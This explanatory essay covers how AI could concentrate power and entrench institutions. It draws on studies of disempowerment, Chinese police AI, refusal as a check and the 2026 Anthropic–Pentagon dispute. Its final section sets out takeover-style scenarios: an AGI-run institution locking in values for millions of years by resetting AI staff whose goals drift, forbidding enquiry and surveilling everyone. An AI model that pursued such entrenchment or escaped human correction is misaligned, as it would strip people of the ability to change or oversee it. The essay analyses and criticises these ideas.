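The officials had a system that everybody was obliged to use, a list of people, and a colour that barred people from entry. They did not need to persuade the depositors or predict what they would do, so persuasion experiments would greatly underestimate the power of such a system. But that power can also fail. The depositors compared their phones, the story spread, and the officials lost their protection within weeks.

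### From small effects to a controlled population

Small average effects don't amount to control by themselves. In the government trials, 17.5% of people acted without a nudge, and the average nudge added 1.4 percentage points. Reaching a majority would take more than 23 such nudges, even if each added the full 1.4 points. Later nudges would almost certainly add less, because the people who are easiest to move would already have acted.

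To control a population, someone would first need to reach nearly everyone repeatedly, because the effects of persuasion fade. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach deserves as much attention as the strength of each message. A few widely used assistants could provide that reach. They would then have to push people in the same direction, whereas companies and political parties now spend much of their effort pushing people in opposite directions. Several firms' assistants could push the same way without a conspiracy if the firms built them on the same model or had to obey the same government.

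The controller would also need a way to pressure people who ignored the message. Prices and access can provide one, but only if people can't go elsewhere. A shop that punishes its customers loses them, while a government that links benefits, bank accounts, travel and identity checks can severely penalise people who refuse. Linking these systems also makes mistakes more harmful, because one wrong flag can cut a person off from several services at once.

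Researchers could test for each of these conditions separately, for example by measuring how many people depend on one assistant and how hard it is for them to switch. Platforms could turn off personalised recommendations for a random group of users to measure how much the recommendations change behaviour over a year. An experiment in which one message works well does not establish whether any of these conditions holds.

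Finally, the controller would need the staff who run the systems to cooperate, or a way to run the systems without them. In Zhengzhou, someone still had to turn the codes red, and others were able to investigate.

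## What happens when institutions need fewer people's cooperation

The officials in Zhengzhou needed colleagues to help turn the health codes red. If software had done it on their command, nobody could have refused. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and five colleagues published in January 2025, extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people to function, and that AI could gradually end this dependence without a coup or an AI rebellion.

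### The argument, premise by premise

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a shop, but they also influence them without trying, because institutions depend on them. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and a company needs customers with wages to spend. The paper suggests that this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century.

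Those percentages show that the economy depends on people, but they don't show that institutions treat people well for that reason. Some historical evidence supports that explanation. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed taxes and recruits had to bargain with their subjects. But a ruler who needs people may also try harder to control them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

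Machines have replaced human work for centuries, but a loom or a calculator took over one kind of task, and people moved on to others. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI is different because it could also do the work they would move on to. This is a forecast, since nobody has data on an economy where that has happened. On a small scale, software already lets agencies do more with fewer staff, as Centrelink did with Robodebt.

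Institutions that keep people involved are then at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two insurers sell the same cover. One employs people to review every refused claim, which adds £20 to the premium, and the other leaves refusals to software. Many customers will choose the cheaper policy because they don't expect to have a claim refused, so the first insurer must dismiss its reviewers or lose business. Military rivalry puts similar pressure on states. The pressure is weaker where a law binds every competitor, such as one requiring both insurers to employ reviewers. It hardly applies to a benefits office, which has no rivals, although a tight budget can have the same effect.

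Some institutions already reward harmful behaviour, and AI could make those rewards easier to pursue. A company that earns a share of the savings from refused treatment, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, could in principle use software to find the patients least likely to appeal. There is no sign that the pilot's contractors do this, but the payment scheme would reward it.

The last premise is that losses in one part of society weaken people's position in the others. A firm that replaces its workers can spend some of the extra profit on lobbying against a tax on automation, while the workers no longer earn the wages that funded their union. The paper cites the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence legislation and public attitudes. This example shows that economic power can bring political and cultural influence, but also that the process can stop, since many governments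 eventually restricted tobacco.

### Richer but less important

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose households account for 70 of the 100 units spent in an economy. The economy then grows tenfold, to 1,000 units, and household spending doubles to 140, while AI-run businesses that mostly trade with one another account for the rest. People can buy twice as much as before, and statistics on growth and living standards would look excellent, but people now direct 14% of the economy instead of 70%.

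In the absolute kind, people struggle to get the basics. A family's income might rise from £2,000 to £3,000 a month while AI companies bid up land and electricity prices, until rent, food and heating cost £3,300. Entertainment could still be almost free, because computing would be cheap.

The paper compares relative disempowerment in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples' artists have better tools and reach more people than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

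The paper regards having only 14% of the spending as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most resources towards their own ends. Someone who cares only about living standards might happily accept that share. Another worry is that people would then find it harder to resist if rents and food prices began to rise.

### The comparison with oil states

The closest comparison is with "rentier states", which live on revenue from oil or other resources. A government that sells oil needs little tax revenue, so its citizens have less leverage over it and less reason to watch how it spends. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The paper argues that governments could end up in the same position if most of their revenue came from AI companies.

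Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely on resources. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. Many countries that will collect money from AI companies already have elections, courts and a free press, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia.

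The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect. Oil revenue pays for soldiers, police and clerks but doesn't replace them, so even the richest oil monarchy depends on people who might disobey. AI could both generate revenue and do these people's work.

### What Chinese police bought after protests

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a state against its citizens comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of 2,997,105 government procurement contracts. They identified the contracts that police and other security agencies signed with makers of facial-recognition AI.

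They found the police bought more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra incidents, against an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

This could be a coincidence if, for example, booming cities have both more protests and bigger police budgets. The researchers therefore used weather conditions such as thunder, which have no obvious connection with police budgets but affect whether a protest happens locally on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China. When the researchers counted only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

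Did the purchases work? Comparing the number of protests in places with and without AI would be misleading, because the police bought it where they had seen trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest the same protest-friendly weather brought to places with different amounts of police AI. Their main estimate is

effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

Here *A* is an area's existing stock of police AI, measured in standard deviations above the average. Weather and unrest are also in standard deviations. With an average stock, the effect of weather on unrest was 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it was 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where the police had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no difference. Facial-recognition companies also sold AI to hospitals, schools and public banks,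 but those sales had no clear effect on unrest. This suggests that the reduction came from the police's use of AI rather than from the local government's general enthusiasm for technology.

The estimated reduction is a quarter, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to about a half. The police chose the amount of AI, so unlike the weather, it did not vary by chance. The researchers checked whether past unrest could explain the result and found that it didn't.

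Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the premise that AI reduces a state's need for people, although desk officers can also refuse orders.

The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won their first security contract in an area with recent unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression helped pay for better technology, which the police could then buy.

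Beraja and colleagues caution that their findings don't mean China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They studied one technology in one country, and their data end in 2020. They measured unrest but not citizens' influence on officials, so their results can't show whether officials became less willing to listen to complaints once protests were easier to prevent.

### Surveillance beyond China

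In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four researchers reported that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the importing countries' institutions. The technology may not have caused the decline, since the same motive may lead a government both to weaken its courts and to buy cameras.

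Established democracies use such systems too. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Rich countries buy more technology of every kind, so these figures are a poor measure of repression. Whether anyone can stop a particular use matters more. Ed Bridges of Cardiff sued South Wales Police because he believed they had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping, and again at a peaceful protest outside an arms fair. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force later resumed scanning under new rules.

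### Refusal as a form of oversight

Officials and soldiers can also stop a government by refusing its orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. But refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders obeyed.

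An order that needs many people is more likely to meet a refusal. If each of *n* people would refuse with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one refuses = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is 92% when the order needs 50 people and 23% when it needs five. By reducing the number of people needed, automation can therefore make refusals rarer even if each person is just as likely to refuse. In reality, people watch what their colleagues do, so refusals tend to come together or not at all, and a superior can replace someone who refuses. But even a single refusal can delay an order or bring it to a journalist's attention.

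People also refuse orders they ought to follow. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that same-sex couples could marry, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences that software would have issued.

Mass surveillance used to need many willing people. If an analyst takes two working days to compile a file on someone's movements, friends and reading habits, a million files would keep about 9,000 analysts busy for a year, and any of them could object or leak. If AI compiles the files, a small team could run the operation. Those who supply the AI would then be among the few people who could still refuse.

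### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the American AI supplier Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its Claude models. The US military was using the models on classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to put them to any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

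On weapons, he mainly argued that today's AI is too unreliable. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. In his view this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up.

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic, a supplier, setting limits beyond those in the law. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump accused the company of endangering troops and ordered the federal government to stop working with it. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the Pentagon had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence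 contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and that her ruling remains in effect. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company under the other law by two votes to one.

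Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the difference between the two rulings. Judge Lin read the law before her as requiring a hostile motive, which she did not find. The majority in Washington held that the other law requires only a reasonable concern about risk. It relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency and on Anthropic's objection that an operation the Pentagon was considering would breach the company's terms of use. Soldiers may die if a model refuses to cooperate during a battle, whatever its maker intended. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

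Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending in early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic a risk in a CNBC interview on 20 November, described in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, who can't rely on a product whose terms forbid weapons development.

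After the refusal, the Pentagon could still get AI from other suppliers, and by September it was about to move all its classified AI work to them by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Others in the industry also wanted limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities on Anthropic's side (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*). The practical value of such limits depends on their exact wording and on who decides whether a use breaks them.

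Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but in November it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small company with one big government customer might have given in.

Even a successful refusal by a supplier would be an odd kind of democratic control. Nobody elected Amodei, who says the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Another company might refuse for worse reasons, such as protecting a friendly politician from an investigation. A law against mass domestic surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and voters could hold the people who wrote it accountable.

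### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Predictions about AI can also change how people behave. Workers who believe that AI will soon take their jobs may strike or vote for restrictions long before it has taken many. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by the expectation of advanced AI.

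This is a serious gap in the argument, although *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and coordinate. It argues that the pressures in each part of society would undermine attempts to resist in the others. The record so far gives Jedlička some support. A court case ended Robodebt's income averaging, the Dutch cabinet resigned over childcare benefits, and Australian senators voted to restore aged-care assessors' override. But the first two corrections took years, and they depended on judges, journalists and politicians who were free to act. The Chinese evidence suggests that good surveillance can weaken a protest movement before it can force a correction. Conflict also doesn't guarantee a better result. Jedlička argues that the future could branch in many directions, and some of them may be worse than a slow decline.

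Other critics expect AI to spread slowly and stay under institutional control. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues this partly by comparison with electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise their buildings and work. Slow adoption would give legislators time, but it doesn't refute an argument about gradual change, because agencies that replace one kind of official every few years may eventually reach the same result.

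Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control is the stronger part of their case. Organisations often have good reasons to keep people in charge, including liability, regulation and the consequences of mistakes. Governments have both required human control and removed it. The EU's Platform Work Directive allows only a human to close a worker's account, while Australia deliberately removed its assessors' override power. Neither decision was inevitable, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions still have a choice.

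Voters could also tax AI companies and share out the money. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that this would shift the burden of protecting people onto the state. Citizens who live on government payments have less leverage over the government than citizens whose taxes it needs. The government also gains leverage over them, as in the case of Ruth, who went six weeks without money because of a suspicious bank balance.

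Pensioners are a good counterexample. Many no longer work and live largely on state payments, yet British governments of different parties have kept an expensive promise to raise the state pension by at least 2.5% every year, apart from a one-year change after the pandemic. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and that seems to be enough to protect the promise. A defender of the paper could answer that younger workers tolerate the cost because they expect to grow old themselves, and that working people still run the elections and the courts.

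Alaska has tried something closer to the proposal. Since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, because the state was short of money. Two years later Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore the full dividend. Legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would require, so voters still receive a dividend but do not control its size.

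### Measured premises and forecasts

Plenty of data show how much institutions depend on people today, but there is much less agreement about whether that dependence makes institutions treat people well. *AI-tocracy* measures one way AI can strengthen a state, and its findings on police hiring are an early hint that AI can reduce the need for staff. It is also well established that money can buy political influence. But nobody has yet observed an economy or government that can do without most people, or a loss of influence that spread from one institution to the next until people had little say in any of them. Those parts of the argument are forecasts, as is the claim that the outcome would be permanent.

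Some of this may soon be measurable. The paper proposes tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Researchers could also test the comparison with oil by checking whether governments that come to rely on taxes from AI companies respond less to their voters. For surveillance, it would be useful if police forces published how many people have to agree before their software starts to follow someone.

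## How automated arrangements become hard to reverse

A loss of influence matters much more if people can't win it back. Researchers call this lock-in, but they use the word for three different situations. An office's software may become too expensive to replace. A population may become so sure of a belief that new evidence no longer changes it. Or some feature of society, such as who governs it, may stay fixed for thousands or even millions of years.

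### Three meanings of lock-in

The first meaning of lock-in comes from economics. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can take over a market through early luck. This can happen when returns increase with adoption, meaning each new user makes the product more valuable to the next one, for example because more people know how to repair it.

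A simple urn experiment shows how much early luck can matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. The first draw moves the share from 50% to either 33% or 67%, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

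In Arthur's model of adoption, one product ends up with every new customer. Suppose local councils choose between two benefits programs, A and B. Half prefer A by 3 points, and half prefer B by 3 points. Each council that uses a program adds half a point to the program's value, because that council's staff can help newcomers. At first every council picks its favourite. But once A happens to have seven more users than B, its lead is worth 3.5 points, and even the councils that prefer B choose A. From then on, B gets no new customers unless something changes from outside, even though it may be just as good.

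Long use alone doesn't prove lock-in, since people also stick with products they like. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that even the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, is doubtful, because there was only poor evidence that a rival layout was faster.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply "lock-in" to beliefs, meaning that an idea has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives have faded or vanished. This kind of lock-in need not involve money. An office might be able to replace its fraud model tomorrow but never consider it because everyone there is convinced that the model is right.

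*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the third and most ambitious meaning. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. This doesn't require anyone to be trapped, so a constitution can be locked in even if a ruler could change it but almost certainly never will. Human extinction can also meet the definition.

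Evidence for one kind of lock-in is weak evidence for the others. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, could make money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, paying the supplier, Fujitsu, to keep it running while replacement projects were delayed. This is good evidence that software can be costly to replace. It isn't evidence that beliefs become entrenched, because hardly anyone still trusted Horizon, or that an arrangement could last a million years, because the Post Office was already trying to replace it.

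### When leaving is worth the price

For the first kind of lock-in, there is a simple rule. An arrangement is worth replacing if

yearly harm it would avoid × years of use left > cost of replacing it

Suppose a benefits program does £20 million of harm a year and will run for another five years unless it is replaced. Replacing it with a harmless one would avoid £100 million of harm, which justifies spending £60 million on the replacement but not £150 million. The money the agency has already spent on the old program shouldn't affect the choice, because it is gone either way.

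The answer depends on the assumptions. Even the £150 million replacement is worth buying if the old program would run for eight years, but the £60 million replacement is not worth buying if the new program would prevent only half of the harm.

The agency may also count only the costs to its own budget. Claimants bear most of the harm, in missed rent and wrongful debts, while the agency might lose only £4 million a year on appeals and complaints. That is £20 million over five years, so such an agency will refuse to spend £60 million on a replacement, even though the replacement would leave society £40 million better off. A court can change the agency's decision by ordering it to compensate claimants.

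Waiting to replace a bad program can make it permanent in practice. For example, the cost of replacing it might start at £60 million and rise by £15 million a year, while the program's end date stays the same.

| Decision taken | Harm still avoidable | Cost of replacement | Worth replacing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £100 million | £60 million | Yes |
| In one year | £80 million | £75 million | Barely |
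| In two years | £60 million | £90 million | No |

The program is as harmful in the third row as in the first. If the agency then extends the program because it has no alternative, the harm continues, and the next decision will probably be even harder.

### Why the price rises

Automated arrangements become hard to reverse partly because they depend on outside suppliers. Privacy International, a campaign group, describes in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* how the British government has built AI tools for its own staff, some on outside companies' models. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's responses to government consultations and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Officials call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than procurement, but the government would still have to find and test another model if the supplier withdrew this one or raised its price. That need not be difficult if officials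 have kept old responses that people sorted by hand, because they can check any new model against them.

In November 2026 the chairs of two US House committees warned about Chinese open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' prediction that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

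The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalls that another House committee warned in 2012 about network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but that small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress eventually provided about $5 billion to remove it.

The comparison with Huawei probably overstates the cost of switching models. Removing a Huawei radio means climbing a mast, but a company can often change models by editing its software. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, a coding company, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Cursor would have more work than most, since it built its own model, Composer 2, on top of a Chinese one. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models in the same year that the two fell out. A developer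 also can't switch off an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded.

The House Homeland Security Committee is more persuasive when it points out that much of the use is hard to track. A hospital may buy scheduling software without learning which model the supplier used, so it can't plan to replace that model.

Dismissing staff can make automation even harder to reverse. Canada's government introduced a payroll system called Phoenix in 2016. The government had planned to save money by replacing about 1,200 pay advisers in its departments with about 550 in a new centre. Phoenix then paid tens of thousands of public servants too much, too little or nothing. By then many experienced advisers had left and the old payroll system was no longer available, so the government hired people to correct the errors and kept Phoenix running. It was still developing a replacement in 2025.

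Paper procedures cost little to keep, but staff easily forget them. When criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals went back to pen and paper and continued to treat patients, although they cancelled many appointments. An office that has thrown out its paper forms and has nobody who remembers how to use them can't pause its software for even a week to investigate a fault.

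Governments also rewrite laws to suit software. English prosecutors who relied on computer records once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts have since presumed that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This made it easier for the Post Office to win convictions against people who ran its branches for stealing money that its Horizon accounting system wrongly showed as missing. Reversing such a change takes another act of parliament, which can be slow even when many legislators want it, as with the Australian bill to restore aged-care assessors' power to override software.

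### Do people forget how to do the work?

The best-known evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use such a system, counting only the procedures done without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

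If the AI caused that fall, the result is worrying, because these doctors had long experience and the AI had been in place for only a few months. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. The true fall could also plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between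 patients, the researchers found no clear change in either group.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the staff of an agency that abandons a system would recover their skills. However, the Norwegian trial had few doctors, and half of the experienced ones did worse afterwards and half did better.

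All of these doctors had also learned to work without AI first. But caseworkers at an agency that has used software for twenty years may never have decided a claim themselves. They would have no old skill to recover, and the people who could have taught them may have retired.

### When an AI repeats people's beliefs back to them

In a hypothetical office, 100 caseworkers use the same AI adviser to estimate how many claimants with a brief rise in their bank balance are hiding savings. Each caseworker learns a little from her own cases and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Although this result partly reflects her own opinion, it seems to confirm her view, so she becomes more confident and reports her greater confidence to the AI.

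Qiu and colleagues analyse this kind of loop mathematically. There are *N* agents, one of which is the AI. The weight λ₁ measures how far the AI trusts each person's stated belief, and λ₂ how far each person trusts the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. The group locks in a false belief if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

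The left side shows how confidence changes over a round trip. If the AI becomes more confident by one unit, each person's confidence rises by λ₂ units. The AI then adds up the increases from all *N* − 1 people and raises its own confidence by λ₁ times the total. In the office, *N* is 101. If both weights are 0.11, one unit comes back as 100 × 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21 units. After ten round trips it has grown to 6.7 units, even though nobody has looked at a new case. If both weights are 0.09, one unit shrinks to 0.12 after ten round trips.

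With 101 agents, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. The caseworkers keep learning from real cases, but that evidence accumulates steadily while the echo multiplies, so the evidence never catches up. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to converge on the truth at or below the threshold and has no chance of doing so above it.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because "false" in the theorem means anything other than exactly right. If 30% of the claimants are really hiding savings, a group that settles permanently on 31% has locked in a false belief, and so has one that settles on 70%. A hundred caseworkers who pool their early experience might well end up close to the truth, unless they all share the same prejudice.

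The result also assumes that people don't talk to one another, that nobody realizes the AI is repeating their own views, and that the amount of trust stays the same as the office grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each voice less weight in a larger crowd. If the AI gives each of the 100 caseworkers a weight of 0.01, in effect averaging them, and they give the AI a weight of 0.5, the product is only 0.5 and the group finds the truth. The researchers also point out that fact-checking, and knowledge that an AI gains independently of its users, would work against lock-in.

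The researchers tested the idea in simulations where a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority that could see all their beliefs. The topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. On each of four topics, the simulated people's beliefs ended up close together near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and how much to trust it, and had given them no new facts about the topic. Real people may be more stubborn, and they also get information from the news.

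Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models on another website. If a feedback loop exists, people's messages should become less varied, especially after OpenAI replaces a model with one trained on newer human data. The researchers focused on messages about morality, politics and religion.

Over time, these messages became less varied among people using GPT-4 but more varied among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, variety turned downward at all three model updates for which there were data, though other measures didn't always show the same pattern. Among the most active 1% of users, variety declined on all six measures after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops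 occurred.

Even a clear decline in the number of subjects people ask chatbots about would fall well short of lock-in, because people may have learned what chatbots are good for. Testing whether their beliefs have become entrenched would require giving them good contrary evidence and seeing whether they change their minds.

### Could an institution last for millions of years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a sufficiently powerful institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

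An institution that wanted to lock in a set of values would first have to preserve them. A written constitution is a poor way to do this, because later readers disagree about what it means and can't question its authors. The institution could instead store an AI that understands the constitution and can apply it to new cases. Digital copies needn't decay. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority will be wrong only 0.03% of the time, or 0.001% with five copies. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

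The institution would also need loyal staff. Human officials retire, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders. AI staff would do none of this if their makers could give them the right goals and keep those goals from changing. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that an institution with no rivals would have an easier task than today's AI companies, because it could use slow and inefficient methods. If its AI staff's goals began to change as they learned about the world, it could reset them to an earlier version, or start up a fresh copy of the original to judge their decisions. In the extreme case, it could forbid any philosophical enquiry that might change their minds.

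Finally, to last, an institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a rival power. With its staff and records spread around the world, it could also survive most natural disasters.

The argument is about feasibility, and its authors say they are mostly not claiming that anyone is likely to build such an institution. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about loyalty, because they can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They also note that stability could protect good things, such as basic rights or democratic elections.

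History can't settle how long a regime with AGI could last, because no past regime had it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that regimes have fallen because of invasion, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their leaders, and that AGI could remove all of these causes. Leaders' deaths may matter less than people think. They cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

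### MacAskill's version and its critics

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that something of this kind is reasonably likely to begin within our lifetimes. He adds several ways it could come about: leaders might live indefinitely, people might design the values of the next generation, or zealots might alter their own minds so that they can never doubt their beliefs. The technologies these would require do not exist yet.

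MacAskill also argues that a regime can last indefinitely even if it is secure for only a limited time at first. A world government might initially be secure for ten years, then use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a regime can last for ever depends on how its risk of losing power changes over time. Suppose the risk is 10% in each period of about 1,000 years. The regime then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten periods, and over enough periods it will almost certainly fall. But if the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. To have a real chance of permanence, it must therefore keep getting better at holding on to power, quickly and without end.

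An obvious objection to lock-in is that human affairs have always changed. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball comes to rest. The analogy shows that change can end, but friction stops the ball, and the argument needs to identify what would stop political change. His candidates are the end of death, of important new inventions and of serious rivals. The last is perhaps the least plausible, since it requires either a single dominant power or weapons that make defence permanently easier than attack. Castles also favoured defenders, but that advantage ended when attackers got cannons.

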